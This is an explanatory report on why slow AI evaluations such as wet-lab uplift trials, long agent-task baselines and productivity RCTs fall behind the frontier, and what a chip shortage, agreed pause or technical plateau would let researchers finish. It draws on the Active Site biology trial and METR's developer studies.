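# Slow AI evaluations and what a pause in model progress would let researchers finish

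## What are slow AI evaluations, and why do they go out of date before they finish?

AI evaluations test what AI systems can do and what people can do with their help. Developers and governments use the results to decide whether a model is safe to release and which safeguards it needs. Many evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers can rerun on each new model at little cost. Some questions about risk take longer to answer. A benchmark can show that a model answers virology questions better than most virologists. But to learn whether the model lets untrained people do anything new in a laboratory, researchers have to spend time observing them use it there.

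Slow evaluations take months or years. Developers release several new models meanwhile, so the frontier (the most capable AI models available at a given time) has usually changed before the results arrive.

### Three kinds of slow study

An uplift study is an experiment that compares people with and without access to AI to measure how much it changes what they can do. The strongest form is the randomised controlled trial (RCT), which randomly assigns participants to a treatment group that gets the AI or a control group that usually has ordinary internet resources instead. Random assignment should make the two groups alike on average in everything else, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to the AI.

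The largest public example in biology comes from Active Site, a research organisation. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All participants could use the internet, and half could also use chatbots. This was a wet-lab trial, an uplift study in which participants do physical laboratory work rather than answer questions on a computer.

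Studies of AI agents on very long tasks are slow for a different reason. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps. It depends on a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and the ability to act. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, rates agents by their time horizon, which is how long humans need for the tasks that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded about half the time at software tasks that would take a human engineer around five hours.

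Such a task takes a person many hours, though an agent may finish it quickly. To place a task on the scale, researchers need a human baseline, the measured time or success rate of people on that task, and every attempt at a twenty-hour task takes twenty hours of a skilled person's time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update of the task collection, had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the other 26. Running the agents also takes staff. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that limited capacity can delay a model's result for some time after release or lead METR to skip the model.

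The remaining kind of study tests predictive validity, which is how well a benchmark score forecasts outcomes outside the benchmark. The Active Site trial provides a simple check of this. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, recalled in a February 2026 post for METR that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet in the laboratory, novices with AI were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices without it. Showing that the benchmark lacks predictive validity would take many pairs of scores and outcomes, not just this one. Laboratory success is also only a stand-in for harm, and a check against actual attacks or accidents has to wait until enough of them have happened and been recorded.

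### The stages of a human trial

Uplift trials have the longest chain of steps, and the Active Site trial shows most of them.

A slow evaluation begins with task design, in which researchers choose a threat, pick tasks that represent it, and define success. Hong and colleagues gave each task a success criterion and an easier milestone so that they could record partial progress. They also had to keep the instructions minimal, so participants received an objective but no protocol and chose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Researchers pilot the tasks in a small rehearsal of the trial to check whether anyone can do them and whether the instructions make sense. Around this time they also pre-register the study, which means publicly filing their main outcome in advance so that they cannot later promote whichever result looks best.

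An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, must then approve the plan. It reviews the risks to participants, which in this kind of work include physical ones. The Active Site volunteers, for example, needed safety training before working in a laboratory equipped for moderately hazardous biological material.

Recruitment comes next. It affects when the study can start, and the number of participants largely determines the study's statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Power also depends on how often participants succeed, and Hong and colleagues report that low completion rates limited the power of their study. Novices are comparatively easy to find, but experts are expensive. Researchers can't recruit the bioterrorists or criminal hackers whose behaviour they want to understand, so they use students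 or professionals as proxies.

The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone received four hours of chatbot training before random assignment, so that the control group would not be less prepared. Participants worked on study laptops, and the researchers blocked chatbots on the control group's machines and on the network.

Scoring takes place during or after the sessions. In blinded scoring, the assessors judge each result without knowing which group produced it, so their expectations about AI don't affect the scores. Hong and colleagues also registered their statistical plan before they learned who had been in which group. The researchers then analyze the results, write the paper, get a security review of anything that might help an attacker, and publish. They can also put the paper through a journal's peer review. Hong and colleagues dated their paper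 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session.

Righetti says the trial cost $1.9 million and took dedicated work from four people for over a year. He sees money as less of an obstacle than finding skilled staff, especially people who can run operations. He also expects later trials to go faster now that a team has done one, which seems reasonable for the design work but less so for the rest.

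More computing power would help little with this. It could speed up the analysis and the search through participants' chat transcripts for bad advice from a model, a search Righetti singles out as laborious. It would not make an ethics committee meet sooner or produce volunteers who are free for eight weeks. To pass the cell-culture task, a participant had to keep a line of human cells healthy through three consecutive transfers to fresh containers, and more computing power would not make the cells grow faster or help people learn to handle a pipette sooner. Security review is slow because a responsible person has to read the material and decide on it.

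Testing several models in one trial saves some of the cost. Righetti points out that most expenses are fixed, so giving participants another model is straightforward once they are in the building. But comparing the models requires a separate group for each, and dividing the same 153 people four ways would leave fewer than 40 in each group.

### Four ways a result ages

The best account of how these delays affect trials comes from the people who run them. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run uplift studies or were running them at the time. The interviews covered 16 studies with a median of 110 participants; six of the studies were mainly on biology. Nine were already public and four were under review. The researchers did not expect to publish the other three, for proprietary or security reasons. Paskov and colleagues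 identified nine methodological problems from the transcripts and rated each by how much it stems from AI in particular rather than from trials in general.

The sample is small, largely American, and includes only one person from an AI company. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, well before the May 2026 text. But methodological problems probably go out of date more slowly than measurements of models, and nothing in the later evidence suggests that these problems have eased.

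**The model changes or disappears.** Intervention fidelity was the only one of the nine problems to get the top rating for being specific to AI. It refers to whether the AI that participants used stayed the same as the one the study set out to test. A drug's formula stays the same throughout a trial, but the provider of a commercial chatbot can change the model, safety filters, hidden instructions or attached tools without announcing it. One interviewee, planning a three-month cybersecurity study, had seen public models run code and install tools during the design phase, then watched what was nominally the same model refuse more and more requests. The earlier version was no longer available. The team needed a model snapshot, which is a fixed version kept available for research. Paskov and colleagues propose versioned snapshots as one of their remedies.

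If a product is updated during a study and only some participants in the treatment group get the new version, they are no longer all receiving the same treatment, and the comparison between groups becomes hard to interpret. If everyone in the treatment group gets the update on the same day, the groups can still be compared, but the result is the effect of a product that changed during the study. Both problems are more likely in longer studies.

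Righetti counted four launches of new frontier models during the Active Site trial. Hong and colleagues had defined the treatment as access to any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with freedom to switch between them, so new releases from those companies could reach participants midway. They had also randomised everyone in a single batch, so a release would have fallen at the same point in each person's eight weeks, and the comparison with the control group is still valid. It measures the benefit of having the leading chatbots of summer 2025, consistent with the "mid-2025" in the paper's title, but it can't isolate the effect of a particular model.

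Even if the model being tested stays the same throughout a trial, it loses its relevance when a successor comes out. Righetti notes that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deploying it, far less than a trial needs. Repeating the trial for each successor is rarely practical. An interviewee in the Paskov study said some reviewers ask why the researchers did not try another model, as they might with a benchmark, even though that would require recruiting new participants.

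**Users get better at using AI.** An uplift study measures a model and its users together. The same model may give more uplift a year later because people have learned what to ask, when to distrust the answer, and which tools to combine. One interviewee thought a complete beginner would show little uplift but might do well after six months of practice. In the Active Site trial, 40% of participants with AI never uploaded an image, although the models could interpret photographs, which Righetti thought might help with troubleshooting. Outside developers also need months to build useful tools on top of a new model. For these reasons, an early trial tends to underestimate what people will eventually be able to do with the tested model.

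The effect also complicates comparisons over time. If a trial in 2027 found more uplift than one in 2025, the increase could come from better models, more practised users, or both, and researchers could not tell from the two trials alone how much each contributed.

**The control condition stops being realistic.** Uplift is always measured against a baseline, and that baseline is changing. In 2023, a group limited to web search fairly represented life without AI, because it was still easy to search the web without encountering any. Chatbots have since become part of search engines, word processors and programming tools. Researchers who want an AI-free control group now have to block software, and the resulting group resembles fewer and fewer real people.

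Participants in the control group may also get round the block on using AI. One of the interviewees contrasted this with a drug trial, where patients in the control group have no easy way to obtain the drug. Active Site seems to have managed the problem well. Only 4 of the 76 people in its control group reported any use of AI for the study, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. Its participants worked on supervised laptops in a dedicated laboratory, though, and the problem is harder to manage in ordinary workplaces. METR had to redesign its trial of AI coding tools because software developers had come to expect AI to speed up their work and had begun to run several agents at once (*February 2026 progress report*, 2026).

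Replacing the control condition with a more modern one can hide accumulated change. If each new trial compares the latest model with whatever people already had the year before, each might find a small uplift even as the total since 2022 grows very large. An interviewee called this the "boiling frog" problem. A fixed control condition avoids it but becomes unrealistic over time, so a careful researcher would want both kinds of control, which requires more participants.

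**The tasks become too easy.** A test can only distinguish between models that fail some of it. When Cotra wrote in March 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end was so high because the model already solved nearly every task in the collection, leaving few that could show where its limit lay. METR had by then added longer tasks, but these need longer human baselines, so adding them is slow too.

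Wet-lab trials have so far had the opposite problem. In the Active Site trial, only about one participant in seventeen completed the core sequence, with or without AI, which left plenty of room for future models to improve but very few successes to compare. Designers have to choose between hard tasks, which will stay informative for years but give a weak result today, and medium-difficulty tasks, which give a clear result today but may be useless two model generations later. Using milestones and step-by-step records of progress, as Hong and colleagues did, eases this tradeoff somewhat.

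### How far the frontier moves during a study

A small calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose that some measure of capability doubles every *T* months, and that *L* months pass between fixing the models for a study and publishing the results. After *T* months the frontier has doubled, after 2*T* it has quadrupled, and in general it has grown by a factor of

2^(*L*/*T*).

In the Active Site trial, *L* was about 7.8 months, from the first session on 26 June 2025 to the paper of 18 February 2026. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts *T*, the doubling time of the time horizon, at 3.6 months. The exponent is then 7.8/3.6, about 2.17, so the frontier time horizon grows roughly 4.5-fold before anyone can read the result.

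That figure applies to a trial with the same delays at late 2026's pace of progress. The frontier moved less during the actual trial. METR's longer-run estimate, for 2019 to 2025, was a doubling about every seven months, and at that rate the growth is a factor of 2.2. The table breaks down the delay.

| Period | Length in months | Growth if *T* = 3.6 | Growth if *T* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to last laboratory session | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
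| Last session to publication | 5.9 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| First session to publication | 7.8 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| A full year, for comparison | 12 | 10.1 | 3.3 |

Three quarters of the delay came after the last participant session. Publishing faster would therefore have kept the result more current than shortening the trial. It still could not have removed the problem, because with a doubling time of 3.6 months, the frontier will have at least doubled by the end of any study that takes longer than that from start to finish.

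The formula is sensitive to the doubling time, *T*, so errors in *T* matter. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a re-analysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), carried the uncertainty in human completion times through METR's calculations. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons themselves were much less certain. A 10% error in the 3.6-month doubling time would put growth between 3.9-fold and 5.3-fold, which would not change the conclusion.

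The meaning of this growth is less certain. METR measures time horizons on software tasks, and the 4.5 is a multiple of task length. Even within software, equal multiples are not equally large steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The frontier may move faster or slower in biology, persuasion or cyber attack than in software engineering, and a model with a time horizon 4.5 times as long is not 4.5 times as dangerous. Outside software, the number is a rough guide to how out of date a result may be.

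### How far behind published research runs

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the models tested in the wider research literature trailed the best ones available. They searched 112,303 records from 2022 to early 2026 and kept 18,574 papers that tested named language models on tasks in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. They scored each paper's best model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and assigns 150 points to OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025. They then compared that score with the score of the best model available on the date of the test.

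The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the frontier. Gringras and Salahshoor describe this gap as almost one model generation, and about 1.3 times the distance between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap widened by 4.07 points with each year of publication. About one paper in six tested the best model then available.

These figures depend on assumed test dates. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could examine stated when the tests took place. For the rest, they assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score, the median gap was 3.52 points. That gap may be smaller because authors who report their dates are more careful in general and choose newer models, or because 180 days is too short an estimate for the other papers. If papers typically take longer to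 appear, the tests took place earlier, when the frontier was weaker, and the tested models were closer to it than 10.45 points suggests. Assuming a delay of 365 days lowered the median to 3.83, close to the figure for papers with known dates, while assuming no delay raised it to 14.84.

It is unclear how much of the gap comes from slow peer review and how much from other causes, such as the price of the best models. The paper's April 2026 abstract put about a quarter of the gap within the window that peer review would explain, but the revised text drops this estimate. Gringras and Salahshoor now state that one cannot simply subtract a typical publication delay from the median gap, because the calculations for different delays use different dates and partly different papers. The one-quarter figure is therefore unreliable.

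Some of the lag has nothing to do with review. In 174 papers from 2025, the best model tested was one the authors named as GPT-3.5 or GPT-3, although far stronger models had long been on sale. Running a test on a frontier model with extended reasoning can cost 10 to 100 times as much per unit of text as running it on a cheaper model from the same company. Most of these papers also report tests that are quick compared with a wet-lab trial. Slow methods are therefore one of several reasons published evidence trails the frontier, and researchers with small budgets could go on testing old models even if the frontier stood still.

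### What counts as a stall

A stall is a period in which the frontier stops improving, or nearly stops, for any reason. During a stall, *T* in the formula above becomes very long and the growth factor stays close to 1, however many months a study needs.

Model progress could stall in three ways. A shortage of the specialised chips used to train and run models could prevent developers from building better ones. Governments or companies could agree to a pause. Or progress could reach a technical plateau, where more computing power, data and research bring hardly any improvement. An agreed pause might have a start date and a minimum length, so researchers could plan a trial around it. If a shortage or plateau caused the stall, they might recognise the stall only several months in.

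## What would a stall hold still, and what would keep changing?

A stall only stops better models from arriving. The best model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) remain the best available, but people keep improving the software around the model, learning to use it, and defending against its misuse. A trial measures the combined effect of all this, so two trials of the same weights a year apart could give different results. How much the frontier itself changes depends on what caused the stall.

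### What changes around a fixed model

Scaffolds are the most obvious thing that would keep changing. Developers can give a model better tools, memory and instructions without retraining it, so an agent that failed a long task in January may complete it in June. Better scaffolds could also change the results when people do the work with AI's help. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that AI slowed programmers down, but warned that better prompting or scaffolding of the same models might speed them up.

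Safeguards can shift results in the opposite direction. A company can tighten its filters without launching a new model, so the rise in refusals that Paskov and colleagues heard about could continue during a stall. Researchers would still need a snapshot of the model and a record of its filters at the time.

Defenders would have the same model as attackers and more time to use it. If they spend a year finding and repairing weaknesses in common software, an attack that works in the first month of a stall may fail in the twelfth. A trial would detect this change only if researchers updated its target software, and it would then measure less uplift from the same model.

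Open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards, would continue to catch up. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls 16- to 60-fold each year. At 16-fold, a model that took 10^26 arithmetic operations to train would take about 6 × 10^24 a year later, which many more organisations could afford. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three much lower estimates, with halving times of six to eight months, or roughly a three- to fourfold fall each year, and questions how much they mean. Even at these slower rates, a trial of a well-guarded commercial model would lose relevance once an unguarded equivalent became available.

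### Three kinds of stall

The table compares the possible causes. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Post-training follows, and much of it is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems.

| Cause | What stops | What can continue | Computing power for evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip shortage | Growth in computing power, so also larger training runs | Better algorithms, data and post-training on existing chips | Scarce |
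| Agreed pause | Whatever the agreement limits | Whatever the agreement leaves out | Possibly plentiful, if training chips fall idle |
| Technical plateau | Gains from further training of any kind | Better scaffolds, cheaper models | Plentiful, if companies keep buying chips |

### A chip shortage

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the computing power behind AI models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and one foundry in Taiwan makes almost all of the chips that provide it. If that foundry stopped shipping, developers could keep using the chips they already had, but their computing power would stop growing.

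Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train (reported by the Chinese outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Companies could repeat runs of that size on the chips they have. Whether the resulting models would be better depends on how much progress comes from algorithms and how much from computing power.

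A first estimate treats compute and algorithms as separate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives growth in training compute of about 5-fold a year for the largest models, and improvement in algorithmic efficiency of 2- to 6-fold. If these multiply, algorithms account for between log 2/(log 2 + log 5) and log 6/(log 6 + log 5) of the total, or 30% to 53%. If compute stopped growing and time horizons slowed in proportion, progress would slow but hardly stall. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months would lengthen to between 7 and 12 months, and frontier time horizons would grow 1.6- to 2.2-fold during a study as long as the Active Site trial, instead of 4.5-fold.

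But algorithmic progress may itself depend on computing power, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model on this assumption. An algorithmic multiplier *A* makes each unit of training compute more effective, and it improves at a rate of

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) *E*^*λ*,

where *E* is the computing power spent on experiments, *λ* is how much that spending helps, and *β* is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In the long run, growth in the time horizon is then proportional to growth in computing power. If compute growth halves, so does horizon growth, and if it stops, horizon growth eventually stops too.

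For someone planning a trial, the slowdown could take a long time. With *E* fixed, the growth rate of *A* shrinks as *A* rises but never reaches zero. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have improved about 3.5-fold a year. If growth starts at that rate and *β* is 1, a value chosen for illustration, the growth rate would take almost ten months to halve, and *A* would double in that time.

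Their evidence for the model is limited. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in each. This supports the assumed link between compute and horizon when algorithms are fixed, but it can't show that algorithms stop improving when compute stops growing. The model also assumes that AI systems won't do enough research to speed up progress without more chips. That assumption looks weaker now than it did in 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot judge how much of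 the speedup would remain if computing power were frozen.

Historical evidence gives some support to the view that algorithmic progress depends on growing compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it measured between 2017 and 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. These were the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. The figure relies on extrapolation from smaller experiments. If it is roughly right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady flow of new ideas came from the growing benefit of two old ones, and that benefit would stop growing if training runs did.

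In reply, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have favoured algorithms suited to large runs because they expected larger runs, and that under a long freeze they might find ones suited to small runs instead. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, replies that AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress over a few months at a time, too short a period for growth in scale to inflate the figures much. He is guessing about how they measure it and asks them to publish the data.

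An experiment at fixed scale supports the first reply. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. With a budget of 10^19 operations, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains would make training about 44 times as efficient over six years, or 1.9 times per year, with no growth in compute. But the budget was ten million times smaller than a run of 10^26 operations, and larger compute budgets elsewhere may have helped produce the better methods and data. A chip shortage would probably slow the frontier within months but leave it moving for a year or more.

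A shortage would also make some evaluations harder to run. It would barely affect wet-lab trials, because a few dozen people using chatbots need little computing power. Studies of agents need much more, because an agent may work for hours on each attempt and researchers need many attempts. Paying customers would want the same chips for their own agents. Efficiency gains would offset some of this. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year, with about 3-fold of that due to better algorithms. The rest came from better hardware and market forces such as competition, and a shortage could halt or reverse those gains. Companies short of chips would also have a reason to retire old models, including snapshots that researchers were still using. Evaluators would be wise to secure computing power and access to the models they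 need in advance.

### An agreed pause

The terms of an agreed pause would decide what it froze. In the most concrete recent proposal, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) suggested pretraining loss as a shared measure for pacing AI development. Loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after pretraining, so lower is better. Developers would each commit not to go below a common loss limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models.

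Such a limit would not restrict post-training, an objection Kaplan (2026) raised among others in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply. According to a Chinese news report on the reply, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also thought developers could make their loss look worse without weakening the model. He proposed tracking the capability of finished models as well, which would be the better limit for evaluators because they test finished models.

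In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (November 2026), Ivanov estimated how much models would still improve under a pretraining limit. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released from January 2025 to July 2026 and predicted each one's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and the quality of its pretrained base. For a base of fixed quality, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% as fast as the best open-weight models improved overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). A year's gain is two thirds of the gap that Gringras and Salahshoor describe as almost one model generation. Ivanov doubts that his result applies neatly to the leading commercial models. Companies would also put more effort into post-training if pretraining were capped, so the true figure could be higher.

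A pause on training alone would still let companies release models they had already trained one by one, so participants in a trial could get a better model halfway through. Anthropic's December 2026 charts included three internal models, from August, September and November, that it had not released, and 机器之心 noted that the November model scored well above the company's best public model. Developers could also spend the pause looking for better training methods, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. The frontier might then jump when the pause ended, so a study would be most useful if it reported before then.

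### A technical plateau

Pretraining showed no sign of a plateau in late 2026, as Raschka (2026) concluded from OpenAI's loss figures in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the preceding years. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) offered the less dramatic explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research and unused computing power at once.

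If gw is right, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Its models still got much better through post-training and the shift to reasoning. Across the industry, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, during this period, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. If researchers had started a two-year trial because pretraining looked flat, the model they were testing would have been obsolete by the time they finished.

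A real plateau would require pretraining, post-training and extra computing at run time to all stop improving models at the same time. This might be the most convenient stall for evaluators, because the frontier would be stable and chips would be plentiful. But tests that had become too easy could make it look as if progress had stopped when it had not.

### METR's experiments with software developers

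Even if the model stays the same, a trial needs people willing to work without it. METR's two experiments on programmers' productivity are the best evidence of how quickly they can become scarce.

In the first, Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could still use search engines, some of which had AI built in.

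The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, partly by labelling 143 hours of screen recordings, and found evidence that five contributed to the slowdown. They could not entirely rule out that the slowdown was an artefact of the experiment, but the result held up under different methods of analysis.

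METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, covering 57 developers, 10 of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. The estimated change in task time with AI was −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the 47 new ones (interval −15% to +9%), and both intervals include zero.

METR judged these data unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. AI would probably have helped most with the missing tasks and people, so METR thinks its estimates understate the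 speedup. Some developers also ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

METR repeated its study and published the data, which other people have reanalysed, although The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* (2026) reported that METR could not repeat it at all. A pseudonymous reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), found an overall speedup of 6%. The speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the cases where AI had helped most, which raised the estimate to about 20%. This adjustment is deliberately generous, but it cannot account for tasks unlike any that developers submitted,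 such as one that would take twenty hours by hand.

The follow-up does not isolate the effect of adoption, because the models had improved since the first study and METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which it thinks also put people off. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* gives some reason to think that the problem depends on neither change. In it, a participant in the first study recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, in early 2025, when the models were weaker and the pay was three times as high. Habit and expectation were already enough to distort which tasks entered the study, and both could keep growing during a pause in model progress.

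### Settled users or a missing control group

A stall could still improve uplift studies by giving people time to learn. One of the experts in the Paskov interviews distinguished how well people use AI for a task now from how well they would use a newly launched model after a few years of practice. The second is often the one that matters for safety. During a stall, researchers could repeat a trial on the same snapshot every six months with new participants. If uplift rose and then levelled off, the later trials would show what experienced users can do. Some groups would need to keep the original scaffold, or researchers could not tell whether uplift rose because users became more skilled or because the tools improved.

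Skill at using AI might take a long time to level off during a stall in models, because companies could keep releasing new tools to learn. In the first METR study, 93% of developers had used chatbots before, but only 44% had used Cursor.

Meanwhile, the control group could become harder to recruit. The studies most at risk are long trials like METR's, in which professionals such as programmers or security specialists do their own work and already rely on AI for it. Assigning each person to one condition for the whole study would stop them from choosing tasks according to the condition they might draw. But METR expects that design to make it even harder to recruit people willing to work without AI, and to reduce statistical power. Human baselines for long agent tasks have a similar problem if they are meant to show unaided work, since someone used to AI has to give it up for days. This problem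 affects new tasks, because baselines that researchers have already measured remain usable.

This problem should be much smaller in wet-lab trials with novices, because researchers assign the tasks and supervise laptop use, and people who have never worked in a laboratory have no habit of using AI there. But if people get out of practice at searching and reading for themselves, the control group will do worse than an earlier one would have, and measured uplift will rise even though AI helps no more than before. Checking whether benchmark scores predict recorded harm doesn't require an AI-free group.

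For trials with professionals, losing the control group seems the greater danger, because METR had this problem within a year of its first study. These trials should therefore recruit their AI-free groups early in a stall, even though the participants with AI will still be learning. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that participants can't select. Another option is to give the control group an older model instead of no AI, which more people would accept, but that would measure only the gain from one model to the next.

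Experts in the Paskov interviews also suggested using staggered product launches as natural experiments, comparing people who get a new model early with those who get it later. During a stall there would be no new models to launch, but researchers could still study staggered launches of new scaffolds and features.

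## What could biological misuse trials establish if the models stopped changing?

Novices who will work in a laboratory without AI are easier to find than programmers who will write code without it, so researchers would be fairly free to run more biology trials during a stall. The size of the effect they were looking for would mainly determine what they learned. The results of the 2025 Active Site trial were consistent with a wide range of possible effects.

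### The Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues recruited their 153 participants around Boston. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to the AI group and 76 to the internet-only control group. Over the eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus that cannot multiply on its own, and measuring genetic material. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the core sequence of cell, DNA and virus tasks.

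The chatbots ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so the trial came closer to measuring the models' capabilities than the help a member of the public could get from them.

Participants knew whether they had access to AI. To keep the assessors from knowing, two couriers who took no part in the scoring collected samples labelled only with a code. They mixed samples from both groups before handing them over, so that assessors could not guess a sample's group from when it arrived. Most of the scoring criteria were instrument readings, such as the share of cells still alive, which left little room for judgement.

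The table combines results from the paper and from Active Site's plain-language account of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Success with AI | Success with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
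| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core sequence. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is consistent with AI having cut the success rate by about three quarters, multiplied it by more than two and a half, or had no effect.

The clearest sign of a benefit came from cell culture, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, with 79.7% of the AI group succeeding compared with 62.5% of the other group. That comparison is less reliable because it excludes people who dropped out, and AI may have affected who stayed.

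Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test. But it is consistent with the AI group being ahead at 21 of the 22 steps into which the researchers divided the tasks.

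Participants with and without AI both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Between weeks two and eight, those with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Why the trial could have missed a real effect

When they planned the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. Under those assumptions, about 75 people per group would give the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Only 6.6% of the control group succeeded, about a third of the expected rate. The researchers later calculated that, at this lower rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (to a success rate of about 12.4%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17.5%).

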